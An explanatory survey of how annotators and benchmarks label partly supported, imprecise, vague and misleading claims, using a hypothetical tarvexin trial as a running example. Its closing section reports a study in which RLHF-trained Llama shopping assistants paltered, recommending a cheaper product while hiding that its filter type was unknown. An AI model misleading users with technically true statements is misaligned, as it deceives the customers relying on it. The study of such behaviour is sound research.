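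An annotator may be unable to decide for several reasons. *DeepFact* (2026), which covers long research reports written by models, labels a sentence "inconclusive" if a claim in it has neither direct support nor a credible refutation. The label also applies if the reasoning behind the sentence is weak or if the evidence is missing or conflicting. Better searching might settle a case of missing evidence, but it probably wouldn't help with weak reasoning.

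In *AMBIFC*, Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues (2024) tried to preserve annotators' doubts. They turned yes-or-no search questions into claims, and annotators labelled Wikipedia passages as supporting the claim, refuting it or neutral. Annotators could mark a "supporting" or "refuting" label as "uncertain". They could also mark a neutral passage as "relevant", to distinguish it from passages unrelated to the claim.

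One of the claims was that recording a conversation is illegal in Illinois. According to the passage, only secret recording is illegal. An annotator could reasonably label the claim "refuted", because open recording is legal, or "neutral", because the claim doesn't specify the kind of recording. Glockner and colleagues accept both readings. They record the proportion of annotators who chose each label, known as soft labels, rather than settling on a single label.

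At least one annotator flagged 26,680 of the 51,369 pairs of claims and passages. Alpha was 0.206 for the flagged pairs, compared with 0.553 for unflagged pairs with at least five annotations. Annotators also gave both supporting and refuting labels to 22% of the flagged pairs, about twice the share among the unflagged ones. This suggests that annotators often know when someone else could reasonably disagree with them. But soft labels don't measure partial truth either, because a claim isn't 60% true just because three out of five annotators consider it supported.

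### VeriGray's formal definitions

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, try to define the doubtful cases precisely. They argue that annotators disagree about faithfulness largely because nobody has told them how much outside knowledge they may use. In one example, a news article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a model's summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. An annotator who knows that the Masters winner gets a green jacket would probably call the summary faithful, while one who doesn't would find no support for it in the article.

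Their dataset, VeriGray, contains 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. The researchers reused documents and summaries from Bao and colleagues' test set, discarded the old labels, and added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B.

Annotators label each sentence by following a decision tree. They first decide whether the sentence contains any facts. If it doesn't, as with "Would you like to learn more?", they label it No-Fact. If it does, they check whether the document supports it, and if the document doesn't, they search the web for outside knowledge that does. They can label a sentence Out-Dependent only if they can link to a reliable page. If neither the document nor outside knowledge supports the sentence, they label it either Contradicting or Fabricated.

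If the text has more than one plausible reading, annotators follow the tree for each one. If the readings lead to different labels, they mark the sentence Ambiguous and record all of those labels. For example, one summary included the claim that a factory had moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document supports this if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move.

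In the definitions below, D is the document, E is outside knowledge and s is the sentence. The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies", ⊭ means "does not imply" and ¬ means "not". E ∪ D is the document and outside knowledge combined.

| Label | Definition | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, and D contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in s | 61% |
| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, but without all of those equivalents | 13% |
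| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, but E ∪ D ⊨ s | 9% |
| Ambiguous | Different readings get different labels | Under 1% |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and E ∪ D ⊭ s | 12% |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | About 3% |

For the golf sentence, D mentions the six jackets and E includes the fact that Masters winners receive a jacket. D alone doesn't imply the six victories, but D and E together do, so the sentence is Out-Dependent. Ordinary knowledge of the language doesn't count as outside knowledge, so a paraphrase can be Explicitly-Supported. The researchers also assume that D and E never contradict each other, so no sentence can be both Out-Dependent and Contradicting.

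The Fabricated level still mixes some false claims with claims that nobody can check. Suppose a model wrote that the tarvexin trial took place in Asia. The record gives only Spain and Italy, so a reader needs outside knowledge to see that the claim is false, and under the definitions it would be Fabricated. The definitions separate Fabricated from Contradicting only by logic, although Ding and colleagues describe the division as one of severity. An invented dose, for example, could do much more harm than a contradicted date.

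About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were labeled Fabricated or Contradicting, and another 16% received a middle label, Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. Counting the middle labels as errors would raise its error rate to about 22%.

Ding and colleagues also tested model judges on the dataset, giving each one the label definitions. The best was GPT-5 with access to the web pages that the annotators had collected. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful sentences) was 83.6% on a two-way test that left out the Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences. But all the judges missed most of the sentences in the Out-Dependent and Ambiguous classes, and they usually labeled the Out-Dependent ones faithful. Giving GPT-5 the web pages made its Out-Dependent labels more reliable but didn't help it find more Out-Dependent sentences. The researchers suspect that the judges draw on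 their own knowledge without detecting that it isn't in the document.

The distinction between explicit and implicit support was more useful. The best judge labelled over 60% of the sentences Explicitly-Supported, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful. A person checking summaries could accept those sentences and spend their time on the rest.

### The same claims under three schemes

A reasonable annotator could label the six tarvexin claims like this:

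| Claim | WiCE | PolitiFact | VeriGray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with a placebo | Supported | True | Explicitly-Supported |
| Taken by injection | Partially supported | False | Contradicting |
| 20,000 patients | Supported or partially supported | True | Implicitly-Supported or Ambiguous |
| Spain and Italy, 2019 to 2022 | Partially supported | Mostly True or Half True | Contradicting |
| Halved heart attacks | Supported | Mostly True or Half True | Implicitly-Supported |
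| Most had no side effects | Supported | Half True or Mostly False | Explicitly-Supported |

The claim about places and dates gets a middle label in WiCE and PolitiFact but the lowest label in VeriGray, where one wrong year makes the whole sentence Contradicting. The claim about side effects gets the top label in two schemes but could get one near the bottom in PolitiFact, because only PolitiFact's definitions cover missing facts. The figure of 20,000 could be Ambiguous in VeriGray because it is supported if it means "about 20,000" and contradicted if it means "exactly 20,000".

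WiCE's label for the injection claim is probably the most surprising. The record supports "patients took the drug" but not "by injection". If an annotator highlights only "by injection", the claim counts as partially supported even though it is plainly false.

None of the six is Out-Dependent, but "the trial took place in the European Union" would be, because the record names only the countries. WiCE's annotators would probably call that claim supported. Kamoi and colleagues examined 50 sentences with at least partial support and found that 8% required background knowledge.

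### Can precise definitions keep unlike cases apart?

A common objection to a middle level is that it groups dissimilar claims. If 30% of a model's claims are labeled "partially supported", its developers can't tell whether to correct dates, add missing context or cite longer passages. Two models could also have the same percentage for different reasons.

Ding and colleagues would reply that the problem is vague definitions. They criticise Bao and colleagues' "questionable" label, which covers cases that people might classify differently. Their own results give this reply some support. Nearly all the doubtful cases in VeriGray involved outside knowledge and very few involved ambiguous wording, which a single label would have hidden.

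They haven't shown that annotators apply the definitions consistently. They report no agreement coefficient, and one can't be calculated from the final labels because the two annotators reviewed each other's work. They also had five models check the labels for mistakes, but excluded the Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences. Both annotators were specialists who had published on trustworthy AI, yet the acknowledgements thank a colleague for correcting dozens of annotation errors.

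Definitions can also overlap even when they look precise. *Peerify* (2026), which checks reviewers' claims about scientific papers, calls a claim partially supported if the reviewed paper backs only a qualified or incomplete version of it. In its example, a reviewer writes that a method beats all its competitors, but the paper shows that it beats most of them. The paper contradicts that claim as worded, so the claim also fits the definition of "not supported", which includes contradicted claims.

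Even a precise rule that annotators can follow may give the same label to claims that should have different ones. WiCE's rule is the most mechanical of those described here, and it doesn't distinguish a claim with one wrong year from a claim whose whole point is false. Precise definitions can separate the reasons for doubt, but they seem to help little when one scale has to record several different properties of a claim.

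Recording those properties separately may work better. In *Where did you get that?*, annotators judge how much of a sentence the source supports and, separately, whether the source refutes it. They can also mark a case as too unclear to judge. The tarvexin claim about places and dates would get "partial support" and a "yes" for refutation. If the record didn't give the final year, the claim would still get "partial support", but a "no" for refutation.

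## How should a correct but imprecise claim be labelled?

Neither WiCE nor VeriGray specifies how precise a claim has to be, so under either one, "the trial enrolled 20,000 patients" could get two different labels if the true figure is 20,114. Readers can tell from the zeros that 20,000 is a rounded number. A claim can also be less specific than the evidence. "The trial began in the 2010s" is true even when read literally, but it gives the reader less information than "2019" would. Finally, a claim can be an approximation that is false if read literally. Most people would call 20,000 a fair summary but would call 20,127 a mistake, even though 20,127 is closer to the true figure.

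The linguist Peter Lasersohn explained this habit in 1999 with the idea of a "pragmatic halo". On his account, "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is strictly false if she came a minute later. But the phrase has a halo of nearby times whose difference from three o'clock doesn't matter to the conversation, and listeners accept the sentence if the real time is among them. Adding "exactly" shrinks the halo. By this reasoning, 20,000 is strictly false too, but listeners accept it because they don't expect an exact count. A figure like 20,127 looks like an exact count, so it has almost no halo.

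How much imprecision is acceptable depends on what the listener wants the number for. Someone reading the news loses nothing if a trial's figure of 20,114 is rounded to 20,000, but a statistician who wants to combine the trial with others needs the exact figure. An annotator who doesn't know the purpose has to guess how much imprecision to accept, unless the instructions specify it.

### Tolerance for numbers

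Several later tests started from the rounding rule in SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions with one reference answer each. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had a ChatGPT model compare each answer with the reference and grade it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Their instructions require a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. A reference of "120k" has two significant figures, the 1 and the 2, so it covers roughly 115,000 to 125,000. The instructions include this example, about how many citations a paper has:

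| Answer, when the reference is "120k" | Grade |
|---|---|
| "120k", "124k", "115k" | Correct |
| "100k", "113k" | Incorrect |
| "around 100k", "more than 50k" | Not attempted |

Under this rule, the tolerance depends on how somebody happened to write the reference. If the reference for the tarvexin trial is "20,114", 20,000 is incorrect, but if it is "20k", anything from about 19,500 to 20,500 is correct, including 20,127. The example also lets a model avoid an "incorrect" grade by adding "around", although "around 100k" is no closer to 120k than "100k" is. Another example in the same instructions accepts "1.75" for a height of 1.73 m, which breaks the rule. This was probably an oversight, since the example was meant to show that an answer may leave out the unit.

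Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of these questions, dropped the rule. They had ran the old grader ten times on each of a sample of answers and read the ones on which its verdicts varied most. Near misses were a recurring problem. In one case, a model wrote that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 180 stars an hour, and the reference was 200. The researchers decided to write an acceptable range into each numerical reference:

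| Quantity | Margin | Share of numerical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and inherently exact values | None | 44% |
| About 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 42% |
| Above about 10,000 | About 5% | 6% |

The other 8% were identifiers, codes or errors rather than quantities.

A 5% margin around the tarvexin reference would accept answers from about 19,100 to 21,100. That range includes 20,000, but also 20,127 and even 21,000. The same problem arose with a real question, which asked for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. A model replied that the exact number was 2,111,532, and the reference was 2,111,578. The old grader marked this incorrect, but the new one marks it correct. An error of 46 visitors in two million is harmless, but the question and the answer both contained the word "exact", which in ordinary speech leaves no margin for error.

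The ranges can also be narrower. In the revised "120k" example, the range is 118k to 122k, so "115k" and "124k" no longer pass.

Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. The score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. Since Gemini attempted nearly every question, the gain corresponds to roughly 20 more questions marked correct. That is small, but GPT-5 and o3 were only 0.4 points apart on the final set. Changing the tolerance could plausibly reorder models that close, although Haas and colleagues give before-and-after figures only for Gemini.

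A model judge may apply its own tolerance for imprecision if its instructions don't set one. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Llama 3.3 rejected rounded figures, which the researchers had allowed so that the claims would sound natural. After they changed Llama's instructions, it labelled only about 1% of the claims false, but a second judge, Qwen3, labelled about 5% false, mostly because of minor rounding. The researchers kept only the claims that both judges accepted, so they probably discarded a few thousand accurate ones for being rounded.

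The same study shows how much a result can depend on tolerance. The researchers took a set of claims, hid the number in each, and asked a smaller Qwen3 model to supply it from memory. The model gave the exact value 2% of the time, a value within a factor of 1.25 of the true one 15% of the time, and a value within a factor of two 36% of the time. A statistician would care about the 2%, while someone who only wants a rough idea of the size might care about the 36%.

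### True answers that lack detail

A numerical margin doesn't help with an answer like "in the 1960s". Wei and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by requiring their question writers to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when", and "which city" instead of "where". A vague answer then clearly fails to answer the question, but its grade is still unclear. By the written definitions, a bare year in reply to "what date" is "not attempted", because it does not fully give the reference answer and does not contradict it. Yet when the researchers had another person answer 1,000 of the questions as a check, they marked year-only replies to questions asking for month and year as incorrect.

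In their examples for the grader, the label for an incomplete answer depends on whether it includes an admission of uncertainty. If the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, "Malia" alone is labelled "incorrect", but an answer that names Malia and admits uncertainty about the other child is labelled "not attempted". This makes some sense, because "Malia" on its own suggests that there is only one child.

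*KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart, reports that the original grader too readily graded incorrect answers as "not attempted". Adding three kinds of counter-example to the instructions raised the grader's agreement with human experts on the choice between "incorrect" and "not attempted" from 75% to 98% for one model's answers.

The company Artificial Analysis uses a separate grade for correct but imprecise answers. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked models 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law and health, and a model judge graded each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Partially correct" means that the answer is accurate and nearly complete but not at the right level of detail. One question asked for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reference answer was "24.8", so "25" was partially correct.

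Their instructions to the judge are hard to apply consistently. They kept SimpleQA's rule about significant figures, which makes "100.2 million" correct when the reference is "100 million". But they also give "28.1 million" as an example of a partially correct answer when the reference is 28, because it has more detail than necessary. They label "1.5" incorrect for software version "1.5.0" because version numbers must match exactly, but their explanation calls the answer "correct but incomplete".

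The partial grade earns nothing in the main score. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unanswered questions, then:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Both formulas therefore score "25" the same as "I don't know". Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, calls the index a "Net Score" and defines the hallucination rate the same way. It lists Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest rate, 4%, which means that of the questions the model didn't get right, it answered 4% incorrectly, and the other 96% were partially correct or unanswered. The headline scores don't show how that 96% is split, although a model that often writes "25" for "24.8" would be much more useful than one that declines to answer.

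### Several levels of correct answer

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, propose giving each question several correct answers, ordered from fine to coarse. For the question of where the Guildhall School of Music and Drama has its headquarters, the levels might be the Barbican Centre, London and the UK. They call the method GRANOLA QA, short for "granularity of labels", and it produces two scores for each answer. If i is the finest level that the answer matches, then:

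- accuracy is 1 if the answer matches any level, and 0 otherwise;
- informativeness is exp(−λ(i − 1)), or 0 if nothing matches.

The number λ sets how quickly the credit falls. With λ = 1, "Barbican Centre" has an informativeness of 1, "London" 0.37 and "the UK" 0.14. All three have an accuracy of 1.

Yona and colleagues built a dataset from 12,452 existing questions. They looked up short descriptions of the people and places involved and had a language model write the coarser answers, which gave an average of 2.9 answers per question. They checked 358 answers by hand and found them all true, although 6% were trivial, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer. Another 9% had a problem with the order of the levels.

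The informativeness score depends on how many levels somebody lists, which is somewhat arbitrary. For a question about where a man died, the language model produced "Paris", "Île-de-France" and "France". If it had left out the region, "France" would have been at the second level instead of the third, and would have scored 0.37 instead of 0.14.

### Should a vague answer earn full credit?

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of recalling the number of patients in the tarvexin trial, but can safely write "thousands". If annotators label every true claim as supported, the precise answer scores 0.4 points on average and the vague one scores 1, so the model gets a higher score by giving the reader less information.

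Suppose a correct precise answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points, and a vague answer, assumed to be always true, earns r points. If the model's chance of getting the details right is q, the precise answer earns q − k(1 − q) points on average. This is more than r only if q is greater than (r + k)/(1 + k).

| Scoring rule | r | k | Details pay if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
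| Vague claims count as fully supported | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Vague claims get half credit | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| GRANOLA informativeness, second level, λ = 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 37% |
| Omniscience Index | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Vague claims get nothing, errors cost nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In the first row, adding detail never raises the expected score. Penalising errors more heavily doesn't help, because the threshold is still 100% for any k. Requiring a certain number of supported claims, as VeriScore and SAFE do, doesn't help either, because ten vague claims meet a target of ten as easily as ten precise ones.

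The last row has the opposite fault, because under its scoring a model does best by always guessing. A vague answer is sometimes the best one available, and "thousands" serves a reader better than an invented figure. Partial credit for vague answers therefore seems reasonable. The amount of credit determines how sure a model should be before it gives details, so it should depend on how much harm a wrong detail could do.

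Yona and colleagues also tested a method, called DRAG, for making models choose a suitable level of detail. It collects several answers to the same question and has a language model write down what they have in common. For example, when the researchers asked ChatGPT in 2023 for Mark Bils's birth date, its answers included 22 March 1958, 19 May 1958 and 15 August 1958. All three dates are wrong, but they share the correct year, so DRAG returns "1958". If the answers have nothing meaningful in common, it returns "I don't know".

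Without DRAG, accepting coarser answers made little difference to measured accuracy, because the models nearly always gave specific answers, even when these were wrong. With DRAG, accuracy rose by nearly 20 points on average. However, this score gives vague answers full credit, so a method that produces vaguer answers was likely to do well on it. Stronger evidence for DRAG is that it also achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and informativeness than ordinary answering or methods that let the model decline.

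Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now counts AA-Omniscience towards the company's overall index of models as two separate scores, accuracy (10%) and 1 minus the hallucination rate (5%). This changes the incentives for vague answers. A model that gives a vague but true "25" instead of a wrong "28" improves its hallucination rate without affecting its accuracy score. If the "25" replaces a correct "24.8", its accuracy score falls.

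These tests all use questions written with a reference answer in mind. An annotator who checks a long answer claim by claim has no reference range or list of acceptable levels of detail. The user's question is then the best guide to how much detail was needed, so the annotator should see it. For example, the record supports "The trial ended in the 2020s" whatever the user asked, but the claim is a poor reply if the user wanted the year rather than just whether the trial was recent.

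## How can annotators label a claim that misleads or leaves something out?

A reader learns little from a vague claim, but what they learn is true. "Most patients had no side effects" is also true, but it leaves out the liver damage and so suggests that tarvexin is safe.

It is tempting to treat such a claim as slightly false and give it a middle level. But the truth of a sentence and the truth of the belief it produces are separate matters, and either can fail without the other:

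| Claim | Sentence | Belief it is likely to produce |
|---|---|---|
| The trial compared tarvexin with a placebo | True | True |
| Most patients had no side effects | True | False (the drug is safe) |
| The trial enrolled 20,000 patients | False if read exactly | True (about 20,000) |
| Patients took the drug by injection | False | False |

With a single scale from true to false, annotators have to put both the rounded number and the claim about side effects near the middle, although the two have opposite problems. Marking the words that need correcting, as Niwa and colleagues do, doesn't help either, because "Most patients had no side effects" has no wrong words to mark and needs an added sentence instead.

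### True sentences and false beliefs

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard explanation of how this happens. Listeners assume that a speaker is telling them as much as the conversation needs, so they draw conclusions from what the speaker leaves out. In Grice's example, a professor recommends a student for a philosophy job by writing that the student's English is excellent and that he attended tutorials regularly. Readers conclude that the student is bad at philosophy, because otherwise the professor would have praised his philosophy. In the same way, someone who reads in a model's answer that most patients had no side effects will assume that the answer would have mentioned liver damage if there had been any.

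Jennifer Saul, in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), distinguishes lying from misleading by the difference between what people say and what they convey. She argues that misleading people is not, in general, any better than lying to them. In one of her examples, a cook wants to kill a guest who has a severe peanut allergy. He cooks with peanut oil, and when the guest asks whether he put any peanuts in the meal, he truthfully answers that he didn't. An annotator who compared his answer with the recipe could still label it "supported".

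Psychologists call this paltering, the active use of true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers and colleagues, 2017) studied it in negotiations and found that people who paltered focused on having told the truth, while the people they deceived focused on having been misled. Annotators can disagree in the same way. One who judges whether the sentence is true will accept the claim about side effects, while one who judges the impression it gives readers will reject it. Neither is wrong unless the instructions specify which to consider.

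True statements can also do more total harm than false ones. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) estimated how 13,206 links about vaccines affected American users' willingness to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were more persuasive per view, but few people saw them. Unflagged links that discouraged vaccination, such as stories about rare deaths after a vaccine, reached far more people, and their estimated total effect was 46 times as large. That figure measures intentions, not vaccinations, and it doesn't show that every unflagged link gave readers a false belief. Still, checking only for false sentences would have missed most of the effect.

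### What should the answer have contained?

An annotator can find a false statement by comparing it with the evidence, but finding an omission also requires some idea of what the answer should have contained.

The easiest way for annotators to judge whether an omission matters is to check the user's question. If the user asked whether tarvexin is safe, the answer clearly should have mentioned liver damage. It could have left out side effects if the user asked only where the trial took place. But many questions are too open to show what the answer needed to include, such as the general request for information that produced the tarvexin answer.

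Annotators can compare a model's summary with the document it summarises, as *FABLES* (2024) did for summaries of whole books. The researchers sorted 130 comments from annotators by whether a summary had left out important characters, events, details, relationships or themes. They recorded only a yes or no for each type because the annotators had not listed every omission, which would be impossible for a summary of a novel because it leaves out nearly everything. A summary missing one important event therefore gets the same mark as a summary missing ten.

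Checking an answer against its source document won't reveal an omission if the source leaves out the same information. If the trial's investigators had left the liver damage out of their published summary, an answer faithful to that summary would mislead in the same way. Some programs that detect misleading news therefore look at other reports of the same event. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds articles on the same topic from the preceding days. A language model then compares passages and suggests why the writer might have omitted something, from harmless summarising to distorting who was to blame.

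In *Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, 2026), the model writes out the missing fact. The main example is an article about a violent crackdown on unarmed protesters. It leaves out that, according to other reports, only two officers were on duty and the protesters had tried to storm government buildings. Writing out such facts raised the F1 score for detecting misinformation by 2.56 points in English and 2.84 in Chinese over the best earlier method that considered omissions. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a method misses cases or raises false alarms. The scores are for whole articles, many of which may also contain ordinary falsehoods, so the gain is only indirect evidence that the method finds omissions.

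A list of required facts sets the standard before anyone reads the answer. TREC, a series of search tests, has long used lists that separate vital facts from those that are good to have. In its 2024 tests of models that answer from retrieved documents, one scoring method gave full credit for stating a listed fact and half credit for stating part of it. A stricter method gave no credit for partly stated facts.

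Suppose the user asked whether tarvexin works and is safe, and an expert wrote this list:

- The trial compared tarvexin with a placebo.
- Tarvexin halved heart attacks.
- Heart attacks fell from 2 in 1,000 patients to 1 in 1,000.
- Most patients had no side effects.
- The investigators stopped the trial early because a few patients suffered liver damage.

The tarvexin answer contains three of the five facts and scores 60%. If it had also mentioned that the trial stopped early but not why, half credit for that fact would raise the score to 70%. Yet the addition could make the answer more misleading, because investigators sometimes stop a trial early when a drug is working very well, and a reader might assume that happened here. If only the halving, the two rates and the liver damage are vital, the original answer has one vital fact out of three and scores 33%. The score therefore depends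 heavily on who wrote the list and which facts they considered vital.

Experts can also judge answers without a list, as journalists did when the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had them rate whether AI assistants gave enough context. An expert may notice an omission that no list-writer foresaw. But without a written standard, two experts may apply different ones without realising it. When many models will answer the same questions, it seems better for experts to agree on a list first and add to it when an answer reveals something they hadn't foreseen.

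Whichever standard annotators use, they have to apply it to the whole answer. "Most patients had no side effects" stops being misleading if the next sentence is "A few suffered liver damage." A program that splits the answer into atomic claims and checks each one alone would give the first claim the same label with or without the second. An answer that never mentions side effects is incomplete, but the reader can see that the subject is missing and may ask about it, whereas the claim about most patients suggests that the answer has already covered it.

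### A separate label for cherry-picking

Some datasets give misleading claims a separate category, so annotators do not have to place them on a scale. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. It adds the label "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" to the usual labels of supported, refuted and not enough evidence. The new label covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out important context.

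The annotation process requires an annotator to write down the missing context. One annotator turns the fact-checkers' reasoning into questions, answers them from the web and chooses a label. A second annotator sees only the claim and these questions and answers, and chooses a label independently. For the claim about side effects, the first annotator might ask why the investigators stopped the trial early. Without that question, the second annotator would probably see no reason to doubt the claim, and the two labels would differ. When the labels differ, new annotators repeat both steps, and the researchers discard the claim if the labels still differ. About a quarter of the claims needed this extra round.

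The label's weakness is that it combines two different problems. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) gives the example "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years." From the label alone, a reader can't tell whether sources disagree about the emissions or the speaker picked only the years that fit the claim. The later *AMREx* (2024) also simplifies the definition to claims with both supporting and refuting evidence. That would exclude the claim about side effects, because nothing in the trial record refutes it.

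The mixed class makes up only 6% to 8% of the claims in each part of the dataset, so it has little effect on overall figures. To measure agreement, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second group label 100 of the claims again. Kappa was 0.619 in a version that assumes random guessers would use all four labels equally often, which corresponds to about 71 matching labels. It was 0.503 in Fleiss's version, which accounts for how often annotators actually used each label. If the sample resembled the whole dataset, only six or seven of the 100 claims belonged to the mixed class, and the two groups could have disagreed about all of them and still produced the same figures.

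Accuracy scores for programs have the same limitation. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists 75.2% accuracy for a system called HerO on the 500 development claims, but a program that never used the mixed label could in principle reach 92.4% by labeling every other claim correctly.

### Recording the hidden evidence

In *The Missing Parts*, Tang, Wang and Tung (2025) record what a claim omits as well as whether it omits anything. They took 14,994 claims from PolitiFact and had GPT-4o-mini sort the relevant sentences in the fact-checkers' articles into presented and hidden evidence. A sentence is presented evidence if the claim states or clearly implies it, and hidden evidence if the claim doesn't mention it. The model also wrote down each claim's intent, which is the conclusion the claim invites. Hidden evidence is critical if revealing it would make that conclusion much less plausible.

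In their example, a politician says that unemployment is at its lowest in half a century and concludes that the government's policies are working. The figure is accurate. The hidden evidence is that most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, that the official count excluded many people who had given up looking, and that hotels and shops did much of the hiring. The part-time jobs and the discouraged workers are critical because they undermine the conclusion that the policies are working. The hiring by hotels and shops is also hidden, but it does not affect that conclusion.

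Their detection method, TRACER, lists the assumptions that must hold for the intended conclusion to be true. It then checks whether the conclusion would still hold if each assumption were false, and searches for hidden evidence about the assumptions that matter. The claim about tarvexin's side effects leads readers to conclude that the drug is safe, which assumes that it caused no serious harm. The conclusion fails without that assumption, so the omitted liver damage is critical. The claim also omits that patients took tablets, but the conclusion doesn't depend on this.

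Adding TRACER to an existing fact-checking method called HiSS raised the F1 score for half-true claims from 44.4 to 60.5 on 2,000 test claims. The combined system found 67% of the half-true claims, up from 38%. About 45% of the claims it labeled half-true had a different label in the dataset, so a person would still need to check its output.

The human checks on the dataset were fairly light. People agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 88% of a sample of 50 when sorting evidence into presented and hidden. Two annotators reviewed 100 of the intents, with published agreement ranging from 92% to 99%. However, those percentages seem to count only how often people approved intents that the model had already approved, so they don't show whether people would have approved any that it rejected.

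There is also some doubt about which claims are half-truths in the first place. *Beware of deception* (2023), an earlier study, used PolitiFact's ratings for the same purpose but divided them differently:

| PolitiFact rating | *The Missing Parts* | *Beware of deception* |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | True |
| Mostly True | Half-true | True |
| Half True | Half-true | Half-true |
| Mostly False | False | Half-true |
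| False, Pants on Fire | False | False |

Only one of PolitiFact's six ratings, Half True, counts as a half-truth in both datasets. Tang and colleagues group Mostly False with the false claims because they take it to mean that the evidence conflicts. But PolitiFact defines Mostly False as a partly true statement that leaves out critical facts, which is very close to how Tang and colleagues define a half-truth. Half True also covers statements that are only partially accurate, so neither dataset clearly separates omission from ordinary error.

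### Comparing two beliefs

Two projects from 2026 do without truth ratings and compare what a reader would believe with what the evidence supports.

In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 6,000 news previews, each with a headline and a picture. GPT-4.1 described what a reader would conclude from the preview alone, and then after reading the full article. It labelled the preview misleading if the article would substantially revise or overturn the first impression, for example about what had happened, who was responsible or how serious it was. It did not label a preview misleading if the article only added detail.

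Annotators can agree about every fact and still disagree about whether a news preview misleads, because they started with different impressions. One preview showed a picture with the headline "Members of the Turkish military stand guard in Istanbul's Taksim Square". Most people would take that for routine security, but the article reported that the soldiers had been part of a failed coup. One annotator did not find the preview misleading, because the picture had already suggested a major military action and the article did not contradict that impression.

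Such disagreements seem to have been rare. Three people checked the 1,000 test previews, and Fleiss's kappa for whether a preview was misleading was 0.81. But the researchers had already removed the difficult cases by having Gemini 2.5 Pro label the same previews and keeping only those on which it agreed with GPT-4.1. The annotators also saw GPT-4.1's interpretations and verdict while judging. Unaided annotators would therefore probably agree much less often on ordinary text.

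The largest model tested caught 76% of the misleading previews, while a smaller model from the same family caught 42%. After training on the two interpretations, the smaller model caught 88%, but it also flagged 16% of the fair previews, up from 5%.

In 323 of the 500 misleading test previews, the main problem was missing background or a missing condition. GPT-5 could add at most three words to a headline, and it fixed 78% of the previews by the labelling models' own standard. Proposing an addition is useful for annotators because it shows exactly what they think is missing.

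*RCMN* applies the same comparison to 2,216 public messages that fact-checkers had investigated. It defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants. One post in the study gives accurate American poverty figures and encourages readers to credit Donald Trump with reducing poverty and blame Joe Biden for the later rise. The post gives little attention to the pandemic or to the temporary relief programmes that affected the figures.

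GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the labels, and people checked them against the evidence. About a third of the messages received a second check, but there is no agreement coefficient. Each misleading message also has a label for the main way it misleads. The most common were unsupported inference (25%), exaggeration (23%) and omission or selective presentation (18%). Outright fabrication was less common (16%).

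Five models then received each message with a short description of its context, but without the evidence. Between 84% and 97% of the reader interpretations they wrote had the same meaning as the reference. For identifying how each message misled, the best average F1 score was only 52, from Claude Fable 5. Scores for omission ranged from 9 to 46, and a model can hardly detect an omission when its input doesn't include the missing fact.

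The categories may also cause some of the difficulty. The poverty post leaves out the pandemic, which encourages an unsupported inference about causes, so two careful annotators could easily label it differently. They would probably still agree on the false belief it creates, which is a reason to record that belief first and make it optional to label how the post misleads. It is less clear whether models can recognise a fair message, because only 63 of the messages were not misleading.

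### Misleading answers from language models

Most of these datasets consist of statements by politicians and journalists, but language models also palter, or mislead with true statements. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for replies that people rate highly. The study used Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, two small and now old models, as shopping assistants with access to product details that the customer couldn't see.

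In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Two of the three products had one, and the details for the third didn't specify its filter type. Before the training, the assistant named the two suitable products and recommended the cheaper one, at $302. After the training, it recommended the third, at $268, as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement", without mentioning that the filter type was unknown.

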